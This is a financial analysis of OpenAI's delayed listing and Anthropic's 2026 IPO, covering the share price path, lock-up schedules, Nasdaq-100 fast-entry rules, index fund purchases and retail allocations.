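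Garfinkle thought the safety fears deserved a serious conversation, but wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns. Public fear can also lower the share price. By early December investors were worried about a regulatory crackdown after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, and Landymore counts this worry among the causes of the fall in AI stocks. Safety concerns may therefore have affected the timing of the listing even if OpenAI was thinking mainly about money.

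The June reports are consistent with OpenAI disliking the price on offer and being able to wait. Its accounts and corrected revenue figure then made it harder to get a high price in the autumn. The September alarm gave OpenAI another reason to delay, and perhaps one that was easier to state in public.

### What waiting costs, and what it gains

OpenAI can wait because it raised $122 billion in March. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said then that the money gave the company "a lot of flexibility". It now gives OpenAI less flexibility than it seemed to in March. According to a report by The Information, relayed by Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, well above the earlier estimate of $27 billion a year. At $45 billion a year, the March money would last about two years and eight months if all of it arrived in cash. The $11 billion from the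 autumn would add another three months.

Private money can also come with terms that ordinary shareholders don't get. Some late investors ask for a ratchet, a promise of extra shares if the company lists below the price they paid. If an investor put in $1 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and the company went public at $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $800 million. A full ratchet would oblige the company to issue the investor another $200 million of shares, diluting the other owners. OpenAI hasn't published the terms of its autumn round, so its $1.25 trillion valuation may have come with such conditions, which would make it worth less to the company than the same valuation without them.

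OpenAI's rivals have gained a source of cash that it lacks. Anthropic and SpaceX can sell more shares at short notice, and they can pay for acquisitions with shares that the seller can readily value. OpenAI has to negotiate each round with a small group of investors over weeks or months. Investors have put more than $180 billion into the company, Garfinkle notes, and most of them still have no easy way to cash out.

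Waiting lets OpenAI see how the public values a close competitor. Anthropic's IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had originally expected, and the Financial Times wrote that this made OpenAI's own valuation harder to defend. But Anthropic's shares closed at $111.78 on December 2, which puts its fully diluted valuation at about $2 trillion.

Applying Anthropic's multiple of annualised third-quarter revenue to OpenAI's revenue, about $39 billion on the same basis, gives a rough estimate of OpenAI's value. The multiple was 22 at Anthropic's IPO price, which values OpenAI at about $860 billion, and almost 30 at the December 2 price, which values it at about $1.15 trillion. Each $10 change in Anthropic's share price changes the estimate by roughly $100 billion. Even the higher estimate is below the $1.25 trillion that OpenAI is asking, and it doesn't account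 for OpenAI's far larger losses. The argument for a higher valuation is that OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying, and Anthropic has no consumer business of that size.

A benchmark valuation that moves by almost $300 billion in two weeks is little help in setting a price, but by spring OpenAI will have several more months of trading to go on. It will also face more competition for buyers, as more insiders at Anthropic and SpaceX become free to sell. The Financial Times thought it too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

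## How did Anthropic raise a record sum in a falling market?

Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, while OpenAI was still trying to fill its private round and technology stocks were falling. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, had lost 13% since early October, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). A leadership shake-up at Nvidia and a public backlash against data centres had made investors nervous about AI, Oreskovic wrote.

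Anthropic raised a record sum partly by selling shares for less than investors had once expected to pay. Over the summer they had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, or about $111 a share on 18 billion fully diluted shares. They paid $83, a quarter less. The price was also lower relative to revenue, at about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue, compared with about 32 times for OpenAI at its $1.25 trillion valuation.

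Scarcity probably helped too. Oreskovic called Anthropic the first pure-play maker of frontier models to go public, since SpaceX also launches rockets and Google and Meta have huge businesses in search and social media. Investors who wanted to own only a frontier AI developer had no other listed company to buy. They bought even though Anthropic asked them in its prospectus "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms" and warned that it would balance profit against the public good.

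### What Anthropic sold

When Anthropic set its price range of $70 to $78 on November 10, the offering was 825 million shares, which would have raised $61 billion at the midpoint. The final sale raised $81.3 billion, from 980 million shares at $83. About $7 billion of the increase came from the higher price and $13 billion from the extra shares, all of which Anthropic sold itself. The only existing holders to sell were its seven co-founders, who sold the 23.6 million shares they had offered from the start.

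Newspapers reported several other totals for the same sale, depending on which shares they counted.

| Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $68bn | The 825 million shares first offered, at $83 |
| $79.4bn | The 956.4 million shares that Anthropic itself sold at pricing |
| $81.3bn | All 980 million shares sold at pricing |
| $91.6bn | Anthropic's own shares, with the over-allotment option |
| $93.5bn | All IPO shares, with the over-allotment option |
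| $119.5bn | All IPO shares and the private placement |

Fortune's figure of $79.4 billion therefore leaves out almost $2 billion that went to the co-founders. It is the better figure for what the company raised that evening, but investors paid closer to $81.3 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the private placement together, after fees and expenses.

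By the Sunday before pricing, investors had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, Dina reported. Even at the bottom of the price range, those orders were worth roughly $400 billion. SpaceX had received orders for only twice the shares in its sale. Yet Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week, while SpaceX's took a month to do so. Much of Anthropic's higher ratio probably came from investors ordering more shares than they wanted.

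### The private placement

The seven companies that bought the other $26 billion of shares were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They received Class N shares, which have the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public except the right to vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

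The placement is poor evidence of public demand, because most of the buyers have commercial reasons to want Anthropic well funded. Broadcom, for example, bought about $1 billion of shares, and it also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing. If Anthropic spends the money on chips and data centres, some of it will return to these investors.

The partners also seem to have agreed to spend fixed sums. Anthropic sold them 313,253,007 shares, which at $83 each come to $419 less than $26 billion. If the IPO had priced at $70, they would presumably have spent the same amount and received more shares. Their purchases are therefore weak evidence that $83 was the right price, although they paid as much as everyone else for shares that are harder to resell.

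Some of the money had already been promised. Zinner reported that Google invested about $10 billion and that its commitment to provide further financing fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. That commitment was conditional, so Anthropic gained by getting the cash early, but the total it could draw from Google stayed the same.

Still, the placement made the public sale easier. To raise the whole $119.5 billion from the public in a falling market, Anthropic would have had to find buyers for 28% more IPO shares at $83 or accept a lower price.

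### Was it the largest IPO?

Anthropic's sale raised $81.3 billion at pricing, 8.5% more than SpaceX's $75 billion. Both companies' banks then used their over-allotment options, which added 15% to each sale. This brought the totals to $93.5 billion for Anthropic and $86.25 billion for SpaceX and left the percentage gap unchanged.

SpaceX's sale ranks first only if its total includes the option and Anthropic's does not. That was the comparison on November 18 and 19, before Anthropic's banks had used their option, so a reporter could reasonably have called either sale the record. 金融界's *Anthropic行使超额配股权 集资金额将达935亿美元* (2026), published on November 20, ranked Anthropic first by comparing its $93.5 billion with SpaceX's reported $85.7 billion. The SpaceX figure is evidently net of fees, which slightly exaggerates the gap.

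SpaceX's IPO remains the largest by total company value. Oreskovic put Anthropic second, at $1.5 trillion to SpaceX's $1.77 trillion, but Anthropic's figure is fully diluted, while SpaceX's mostly counts issued shares. Anthropic's issued shares alone were worth about $1.11 trillion at its IPO price, so SpaceX's lead was much wider than the gap between Oreskovic's figures.

### What the over-allotment option did to the price

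The banks had 30 days to use their option to buy 147 million more shares, and they used all of it by November 20, the second day of trading. Anthropic received another $12.2 billion. The banks had already sold those shares, so using the option added no new supply to the market.

New shareholders lost a possible source of support, because the banks no longer had a reason to buy those shares on the market if the price fell below $83, though they could still buy shares for other reasons. "It is less positive for investors," Carsten Hesse of the bank Berenberg told Reuters, in remarks carried by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026). Anthropic, however, secured $12.2 billion that it might not have received a week later.

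### From $83 to $121 in two weeks

| Date | Anthropic's share price | Nasdaq Composite that day |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 | $83.00 (IPO price) | |
| November 19 | $111.50 at the opening, $97.17 at the close | down 2.3% |
| November 20 | $88.91 at the close | |
| November 25 | about $82.80 at the close | |
| November 27 | about $91.90 at the close | up 2.3% |
| November 30 | $106.45 at the close | up 1.5% |
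| December 2 | $111.78 at the close | |
| December 3 | $121.04 at the close | |
| December 4 | $124.17 at its highest, $114.44 at 9:47 am | |

(The closes for November 25 and 27 are calculated backwards from later percentage gains.)

On the first day, the shares fell from an opening price of $111.50 to about $97 within roughly half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of Nasdaq-listed stocks, fell 2.3% that day. The weak market may have discouraged buyers, but it can explain only a small part of the 13% drop. Staff were also free to sell some of their shares, and the first investors to trade had guessed at a price that few others would pay.

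Some outlets reported a 13% fall on November 20, but that was before the market opened, when the shares touched $84.51. They recovered to close at $88.91, 8.5% below the previous day's close. (MarketWatch gives a close of $88.30.) The wider market was little changed that morning, so the cause probably had more to do with Anthropic itself. A plausible trigger is the news, released before trading began, that the banks had used their option. That seems too small to explain the whole fall, though, because the banks didn't yet need to support a stock trading 17% above its offer price.

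The shares fell as low as $73.85 the following week, 11% below the IPO price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). For a few days, the sale seemed to be the kind of weak offering that Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, had warned about beforehand. He had said on Bloomberg Television that such an offering could damage sentiment about AI stocks in general, EconoTimes reported.

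Then the price rose for six trading days in a row and gained nearly 50% from its lowest close. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported the first large gain, on November 27, as part of a general recovery in which chip stocks also rose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported another gain of 15.86% on the next trading day. Over those two days, the Nasdaq Composite rose 3.8% and Anthropic rose 29%. Even if Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the market, the recovery would explain about a quarter of that gain.

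Accounts of the rise describe what else was happening more than what caused it. AiSeek noted that the rise coincided with a debate about Anthropic's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. On December 3, when the shares gained 8%, investors were weighing the technology industry's push for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Neither obviously explains why the company's value rose by almost half in a week. The small float better explains the size of the moves, though not their direction.

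After the market closed on December 3, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, which will oblige index funds to buy the shares. The announcement can't have caused that day's gain, although some traders may have expected it. It may have helped lift the shares to a record $124.17 the next morning. Within 17 minutes of the opening, they had fallen 7.8% from that high, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). Investors had been selling AI stocks before the market opened.

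The swings in the share price make it hard to judge whether Anthropic sold too cheaply. At the first day's close, IPO buyers had gained about $16 billion, which Anthropic might have raised itself by setting a higher price. On November 25 they had a small loss, and the $83 IPO price looked slightly too high. By December 3 they were ahead by $43 billion. An investor who bought at the opening price of $111.50 was down 34% at the low and up 9% on December 3.

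### Why one company is worth both $1.3 trillion and $1.75 trillion

*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a lower value than the $1.5 trillion reported the evening before, although the shares had risen 17% in between. The $1.3 trillion figure is a market capitalisation, while the $1.5 trillion figure is a fully diluted valuation.

After the sale, Anthropic had 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares, about 13.4 billion in all. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, they were worth $1.3 trillion, which is Bhuiyan's figure. The fully diluted count is about 18 billion, or about 4.6 billion more.

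| Date | Share price | Market capitalisation | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18 | $83.00 | $1.11tn | $1.49tn |
| November 19 | $97.17 | $1.30tn | $1.75tn |
| November 20 | $88.91 | $1.19tn | $1.60tn |
| November 30 | $106.45 | $1.42tn | $1.92tn |
| December 3 | $121.04 | $1.62tn | $2.18tn |

The gap between the two measures grew from about $380 billion at the IPO price to about $560 billion by December 3, because the unissued shares are worth more at a higher price. Counts of issued shares also differ slightly. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives a market capitalisation of $1.58 trillion for December 3, just under Meta's $1.63 trillion. That figure implies about 13.05 billion shares, which excludes the 313 million privately placed shares. With those included, Anthropic was almost level with Meta.

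At $121.04, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was 32 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, up from 22 times at the IPO price. Under the assumptions used earlier, including a profit margin of 25%, its revenue would have to grow by about 53% a year for five years, compared with 42% at the IPO price. With half that margin, revenue would have to grow by 75% a year.

A sceptic can point out that Anthropic had published no new results between those two prices, so investors were paying for 11 more percentage points of annual growth without new evidence in the accounts. A supporter could answer that the November price was the anomaly, because investors were selling technology stocks in general, and that revenue had just grown 47% in one quarter. The company's first results since listing will be a better guide than either price.

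### Staff sales and the lock-up

Anthropic let some insiders sell much sooner than SpaceX did. Anthropic's current and former staff, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's reading of the prospectus. Those shares were equal to 28% of the IPO and worth about $31 billion at the first day's closing price.

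Nobody outside the company and its brokers knows how many shares insiders sold. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, so insiders could have supplied at most 37% of the volume. The early release enlarged a small float, which may have prevented an even higher opening price. It also let staff turn some of their pay into cash without waiting months. But investors who paid $111.50 a share may have bought from people who knew the company far better than they did.

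Other holders can sell in stages. The table shows the most that can become available at each date, valued at the December 3 price.

| Date | Shares released | Worth at $121.04 | Total against the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19 | 1,127m in the IPO, 315m from insiders | | 1.3 times |
| December 15 | 303m | $37bn | 1.5 times |
| January 5 | 303m | $37bn | 1.8 times |
| January 19 | 353m | $43bn | 2.1 times |
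| February 2 | 353m | $43bn | 2.4 times |
| Second full trading day after the full-year results | about 1,700m | $206bn | 4.0 times |

More shares can be sold roughly every two weeks after each earnings report, until none are restricted. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including many that Anthropic has not yet issued.

Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch analysis, expected this supply to push the price down if holders sold. The shares have since risen 36% from their November 20 close, but that doesn't refute him, because none of the dated releases had happened by then. Buyers who paid $121 could have read the schedule in the prospectus, though, so a lasting fall would probably require holders to sell more than those buyers expected.

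Some large holders may not sell. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, plans to stay invested, according to EconoTimes. The co-founders together sold less than $2 billion of shares in the IPO, though they may want to sell more later.

The December 15 release comes less than four weeks after trading began, compared with eight weeks for SpaceX's first, but it is small. It equals 27% of the shares sold in the IPO, compared with 143% for SpaceX's first release, and only 2.3% of Anthropic's issued shares. By Bouchaud's rough rule, the price would fall by about 2.3% if holders sold all the released shares. Anthropic's shares have moved more than that on most days in the price table, so even a full sale might be impossible to distinguish from ordinary trading.

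The release after the full-year results is more than five times as large. Like SpaceX's release on October 22, it will follow the company's results within days, so its effect on the price will be hard to separate from the effect of the results.

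## How much of the buying comes from index funds and small investors?

When Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares at the market price. Forecasts of these purchases range from $4.6 billion to $12.7 billion, compared with the $81.3 billion the IPO raised at pricing. Anthropic reserved up to a fifth of the IPO for small investors, so they may have bought more than the index funds will.

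### How an index fund comes to buy a new listing

An index fund is designed to give savers the return of an index, minus a small fee, so its manager copies the index without judging whether a share is cheap. Suppose the index adds a company with a weight of 2%. If savers put in no new money, the manager of a $100 million fund has to sell about $2 million of its other shares to buy the new one.

When index funds buy a newly listed stock, they pay the shareholders who sell to them, not the company. This buying can still help the company indirectly, because investors may pay more in the IPO if they expect to sell to the funds a few weeks later.

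The index counts a new share's returns from its last closing price before entry. Index fund managers who buy at any other price risk a return that differs from the index's, so most buy at or near that close. For Anthropic, it falls on Friday, December 18. Other traders also know the date and can buy beforehand in the hope of selling to the funds at a profit.

### The rule changes of 2026

Until this year, a company had to trade for at least three full calendar months before it could join the Nasdaq-100, and then wait for the yearly reshuffle in December or for another company to drop out. Nasdaq (2026) consulted investors in February on a faster route and adopted it from May 1. Under this fast entry rule, Nasdaq ranks a newly listed company by its total market capitalisation at the end of its seventh trading day. If the company would be among the index's 40 largest members, Nasdaq announces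 after the tenth trading day that it will join, and normally adds it after the fifteenth. Smaller companies still have to wait three months.

SpaceX's fifteenth trading day was July 6, and it joined the index the next morning. Anthropic's fifteenth trading day was due to be December 10, but the rules combine an entry with the December reshuffle when the two fall close together. Anthropic's seventh trading day was November 30, the last day that Nasdaq considers for the reshuffle, so the company joins as part of it on December 21. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have missed this reshuffle and might have waited until December 2027. The delay also moves the index purchases from before the December 15 lock-up release to after it.

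Nasdaq also changed how it treats companies with a small float. It used to exclude any company with a float below 10%, but weighted a company just above 10% by all its listed shares. It has now dropped the minimum, and when it weights a company it counts at most three times as many shares as the public can trade. It had first proposed five times. A company with a 5% float enters at 15% of its listed value, and one with a float above a third enters at its full listed value.

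Nasdaq's new rule helped SpaceX get into the index but gives Anthropic a smaller weight than the old rule would have. Only about 7% of SpaceX's listed shares could trade freely at first (Randewich, *MSCI confirms early index inclusion rules ahead of SpaceX IPO*), so it would have failed the old rule's 10% minimum. Anthropic would have passed, because its 1.13 billion IPO shares are almost 15% of its 7.73 billion Class A shares. Nasdaq would then have counted all 7.73 billion shares toward Anthropic's weight, compared with about 3.4 billion under the new rule.

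Other index providers reached different decisions.

| Index | Wait for a very large IPO | Rule on small floats | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | No minimum, but a reduced weight | Yes, both rules |
| Russell US indexes | 5 trading days | 5% minimum, with an allowance for lock-ups | Yes, the wait and the allowance |
| MSCI global indexes | 10 trading days | Large companies may have a low float | No |
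| S&P 500 | 12 months | 10% minimum | No |
| S&P Total Market Index | About a week | 10%, or a float that is large in dollars | Yes, the float rule |

FTSE Russell's *Market Consultation* (2026) found broad support for its five-day rule but mixed views on relaxing the minimum float. FTSE Russell kept the 5% minimum but lets in companies that fall short only because of lock-ups that end within a year. SpaceX, which sold just under 5% of its shares, may have needed this exception.

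MSCI's *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (2026) says that the fast route into its indexes dates from 2007 and that MSCI changed nothing for SpaceX. In May, an American company qualified if it was worth at least about $26 billion and its float at least about $13 billion. SpaceX's float was worth more than six times that minimum. Randewich reported that passive funds following MSCI's indexes hold about $5.79 trillion, but some of that money follows regional indexes that exclude American shares.

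S&P Dow Jones Indices made the decision with the most money at stake. It had considered halving the S&P 500's 12-month wait and exempting the largest companies from its profit and float tests. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) announced on June 4 that it would do neither, on the grounds that size alone shouldn't exempt a company from the rules. Quick entry would have required funds to buy about $14 billion of SpaceX shares, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate reported by Quartz (2026). That is more than three times the $4.3 billion that JPMorgan expected from SpaceX's entry into the Nasdaq-100.

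SpaceX therefore can't join the S&P 500 before June 2027, and Anthropic can't join before November 2027. Each must also report a net profit for its latest quarter and for the latest four quarters combined. The test uses standard accounting, so Anthropic must subtract the charge on its convertible notes. Anthropic probably can't pass until the huge losses of 2026 drop out of the four-quarter total.

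### How much Anthropic stock the funds will buy

More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Dividing a forecast of their purchases of a stock by $800 billion gives the index weight the forecaster must have assumed for that stock.

| Forecast | Purchases | Implied index weight | Compared with the $81.3bn IPO | Compared with all IPO shares, at $121.04 |
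|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | $4.6bn | 0.6% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| Estimates relayed by Inquisitr | about $6bn | 0.75% | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| JPMorgan | $12.7bn | 1.6% | 15.6% | 9.3% |

*Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Bloomberg Intelligence figure, and *Anthropic pourrait intégrer le Nasdaq 100 en décembre* (ABC Bourse, 2026) reports JPMorgan's. JPMorgan published its estimate on December 1, before Nasdaq confirmed Anthropic's entry. After the confirmation, *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (金融界, 2026) still gave the bank's figure as more than $12 billion.

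Nasdaq's rules can be used to roughly check these estimates. At the November 30 close of $106.45, three times Anthropic's IPO shares would be worth about $360 billion. In an example in Nasdaq's guide to the new rules, $180 billion corresponds to a weight of about 1% in March 2026, so Anthropic's weight would be about 2%. Funds with $800 billion would then buy about $16 billion of its shares, and funds with $600 billion, the sum in Nasdaq's example, would buy about $12 billion. Both figures would be lower if the other companies in the index have grown since March. Even so, JPMorgan's estimate fits the published rule better than the two lower ones.

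Counting the float once instead of three times gives $5.3 billion, which is between the two lower forecasts. Those forecasters may have treated the Nasdaq-100 like most other indexes, which weight companies by their float alone.

This check is uncertain because the same method gives higher figures for SpaceX than published estimates do. At a price of about $150 in late June, it implies a weight of 1.6% and fund purchases of $10 billion to $13 billion. JPMorgan expected purchases of $4.3 billion, and Quartz (2026) reported a projected weight below 1%. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, gives about $8.5 billion, which may include other indexes. Either the rough method overstates the buying or the early forecasts were too low. Forecasts of index buying can evidently differ by a factor of two or three, even when the rules are public.

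Whichever forecast is right, the purchases are small compared with what insiders could sell. The shares released on December 15 are worth about $37 billion at the December 3 price, nearly three times JPMorgan's estimate of the purchases.

The funds will buy more later. At each quarterly review, Nasdaq counts any shares that have become tradable and raises the company's weight, until its float reaches a third of its listed shares. In Nasdaq's example, index funds end up with a tenth of the float. If that ratio held for Anthropic, Nasdaq-100 funds would buy, in the months after lock-ups expire, roughly one share for every ten released, whether or not insiders had sold. Nasdaq does not count releases in advance, so the shares that Anthropic's holders can sell from December 15 won't affect its weight until March at the earliest. Nasdaq may also go on excluding shares that controlling shareholders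 or strategic investors hold.

### Does joining an index still lift a share price?

Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022) that shares that joined the S&P 500 in the 1990s rose by an average of more than 7% relative to the market. By the 2010s the average gain had fallen below 1%, although index funds had become much larger.

Greenwood and Sammon considered several explanations. One is that many companies now join the S&P 500 from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, so funds tracking that index sell as S&P 500 funds buy. This doesn't apply to a new listing, because no other index is dropping it. Another is that traders have become better at predicting which companies will join, and at having shares ready for the funds. This applies strongly here, because anyone who read Nasdaq's rules could have worked out in late November that Anthropic was likely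 to join, and roughly when. However, the study mostly covered established companies with large floats, and the same purchases could move the share price of a company with a small float further.

SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq-100, according to AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026). Most index funds would have bought at the previous day's close, so traders who had bought early to sell to them no longer had a reason to hold the stock, and later buyers could wait for a lower price. But the shares were falling for much of July, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

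The size of the purchases also suggests a small effect. Under Bouchaud's rough rule that each dollar of purchases adds about a dollar to a company's market value, $4.3 billion of purchases would have raised SpaceX's price by about 0.2%. JPMorgan's figure of $12.7 billion would raise Anthropic's by about 0.8%. Price moves caused by ordinary news could hide either effect. Anthropic's shares would provide better evidence of a lasting index effect if they rose several percent more than similar stocks before December 18 and kept the gain in January.

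### Does fast entry make savers overpay?

Parekh compares index funds to geese force-fed for foie gras, because the funds must buy a new share within weeks, before anyone has had time to learn what it is worth, which gives insiders a buyer who can't refuse. *Letter Type B*, a form letter sent to the SEC, also objected that fast entry would remove a necessary period of price discovery, in which trading shows what investors will pay.

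Critics also see a conflict of interest. Nasdaq earns money from listings and also runs the index, so it can offer a company early entry to the index, and the index fund purchases that follow, in return for listing on its exchange. Parekh writes that SpaceX reportedly made early entry a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange. MarketWatch notes that the prospect of joining the index has led some companies to move their listings to Nasdaq. Neither fact shows that the new rules are bad for savers, but both are good reasons to want an index provider to explain why it changed its rules.

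Nasdaq says companies now list when they are much bigger and better known than they used to be, so the market needs less time to price them. It also says its index is supposed to cover the largest nonfinancial companies on its exchange and would be misleading if it left one out for months. Asset managers and index fund managers mostly agreed during the consultation, and some wanted entry within five to ten days. Several individual investors opposed the change in nearly identical letters.

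Alex Bryan of Morningstar's index business similarly argues that a fixed minimum float percentage can exclude a company whose tradable shares are worth tens of billions of dollars while admitting a much smaller one that is harder to trade. This is a good argument for letting SpaceX into an index, but it doesn't establish how soon, or why a company's weight should be based on three times the shares that people can buy.

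Index funds that bought SpaceX when it joined their indexes could have paid slightly less by waiting until December 4. SpaceX joined the Russell indexes after the close on June 26 and MSCI's on June 29, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), and the Nasdaq-100 a week later. It was still trading above $135 each time, and it closed at $132.01 on December 4.

Waiting to buy Anthropic has so far been expensive for index funds. Its shares closed at about $82.80 on November 25, their fifth trading day, but FTSE Russell is not adding them until its regular December rebalancing. If the price stays near $121, funds that track Russell indexes will pay about 46% more than they would have under a strict five-day rule. MSCI moved up its addition of Anthropic to November 30, at a price of $106.45.

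Two companies are too few to show which policy is better on average. The stronger evidence for waiting is Ritter's finding that new stocks lag the market by 20 percentage points over three years. A fund that waits 12 months avoids the first year of that period. But Ritter's average weights every IPO equally, and very large companies may do better or worse than the small ones that make up most of his sample.

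The claim that savers are buying from insiders is also more accurate for Anthropic than for SpaceX. When SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100, its pre-IPO shareholders could not sell for another month, so the funds must have bought mainly from investors who had bought in the IPO or since. Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares from the first day, and other holders can start selling three days before the funds buy, so some of the $12.7 billion could well go to these sellers.

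The sums are small for any one saver. Someone with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund would own about $160 of Anthropic at JPMorgan's implied weight. If the shares lost half their value, the saver would lose $80, or 0.8% of the investment. The index can fall that much on an ordinary bad day. The objection is more serious in principle, because the saver never decided to buy a company with only about a month of trading history, and OpenAI and others may follow the same route.

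### What small investors got

Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the 980 million shares sold at pricing for small investors, or as many as 196 million shares, worth $16.3 billion at $83 each. If the underwriters filled that reserve, small investors spent more on Anthropic shares than JPMorgan expects all the funds that track the Nasdaq-100 to spend. Nearly all of the small investors' money went to the company, whereas the funds will buy from other shareholders.

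SpaceX offered small investors in seven European countries up to 10% of its sale, or 55.6 million shares worth $7.5 billion. That limit applied only to the European offer. SpaceX also set aside a separate 5% for people with connections to the company, but this provides little evidence of demand from the general public.

A reserve doesn't give all small investors an equal chance. They can buy at the IPO price only through a broker that the underwriters have given shares to. The broker divides its allotment among the customers who asked, and may give each much less than they wanted. Everyone else has to wait for trading to start. An investor with $8,300 who got a full allocation of Anthropic shares bought 100 at the IPO price of $83, while one without access could buy only 74 at the opening price of $111.50.

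This is one argument for a large reserve, since it lets ordinary people buy at the price big funds pay. A sceptic would answer that professionals are happy to share an IPO they think is overpriced, but keep the ones that look cheap to themselves. Anthropic's sale had a generous reserve, yet the $83 price turned out to be fairly good for small investors, at least up to early December.

Public data don't show how many of these small investors have kept their shares. Brokers know, but exchange records of trading volume don't distinguish a retiree selling 20 shares from a hedge fund selling 20,000 in small batches. Some brokers exclude customers from later IPOs if they sell within a few weeks. That gives people who hope to buy OpenAI shares in 2027 a reason to keep the shares they have, even if they would otherwise sell.

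Selling early was more profitable than holding for SpaceX, but less profitable for Anthropic. A small investor who sold SpaceX at the first day's close gained 19%, while one who held until December 4 had lost 2%. An investor who sold Anthropic on the first day gained 17%, while one who held was up 46% by December 3. If small investors learned from SpaceX to sell quickly, many of them missed most of Anthropic's gain.

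AAP reports that Australian individuals and entities held about 1.3 million Anthropic shares in early December, worth some $157 million at the December 3 price. That equals about 0.1% of the shares sold in the IPO, and it includes holdings of institutions and of people who bought after trading began.

Better evidence will arrive in mid-February, when large American investment managers have to disclose the shares they held at the end of December. Subtracting their holdings from the total number of tradable shares will give a rough upper limit on what small investors own. The disclosures won't show which small investors bought in the IPO, or how many sold to an index fund on December 18.

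## Did the large listings take money from other companies?

When an index fund buys Anthropic shares, it has to sell a little of everything else it owns. Other investors may also have sold stocks to pay for their SpaceX and Anthropic shares, which would have lowered the prices of the stocks they sold. Companies planning share sales may have found fewer buyers too. Both effects are called crowding out, which means that one company's fundraising makes money harder or more expensive for others to get. There is some evidence that Anthropic's IPO delayed smaller ones. The evidence that it pushed down other stocks is weaker, although they fell very steeply in the week Anthropic listed.

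### Databricks and the other companies that waited

Databricks chief executive Ali Ghodsi called 2026 "a terrible year to go public", but his complaint was more about attention than money. He did not want to compete for attention with the biggest run of technology IPOs in history, according to Dina's *Databricks CEO* (2026). Databricks, then worth $134 billion, had no trouble raising money privately. It closed a $5 billion round at a $190 billion valuation in August (Stanciuc (2026), *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation*). By November it was in early talks at $225 billion, and Ghodsi's stated reason for waiting had changed. He now said the swings in AI made a listing a distraction for now (Dina (2026), *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August*).

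Databricks doesn't represent smaller companies well, because they can't count on raising billions from private investors. Some other companies did list in 2026, including the AI chipmaker Cerebras and Bending Spoons, an Italian company that buys and runs apps. Cerebras went public in May, before SpaceX had sold any shares, so its IPO is weak evidence of whether a company could compete with the large listings for buyers.

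### IPO totals with and without the giants

| Count | Period | IPOs | Raised | Without SpaceX and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Capital | All of 2025 | 202 | $44.0bn | $44.0bn |
| Renaissance Capital | January to March 2026 | 34 | $9.9bn | $9.9bn |
| Renaissance Capital | 2026 to September 8 | | $146bn | $71bn |
| Dealogic | 2026 to about November 19 | 106 | $222.6bn | $55bn to $66bn |

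Other companies raised more money than in 2025, even though SpaceX raised $75 billion. Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026) puts their total at $71 billion by early September, 61% more than all American IPOs raised in 2025. Only three full years since 2012 brought in more.

One company may account for much of that increase. SK Hynix, a South Korean chipmaker, raised more than $26 billion in the United States in July, according to 金融界's *科技巨头掀起融资狂潮！华尔街开始担忧：美股牛市会否就此结束？* (2026). If Renaissance counted that sale, the other companies it counted raised about $45 billion in eight months, roughly what all companies raised in 2025.

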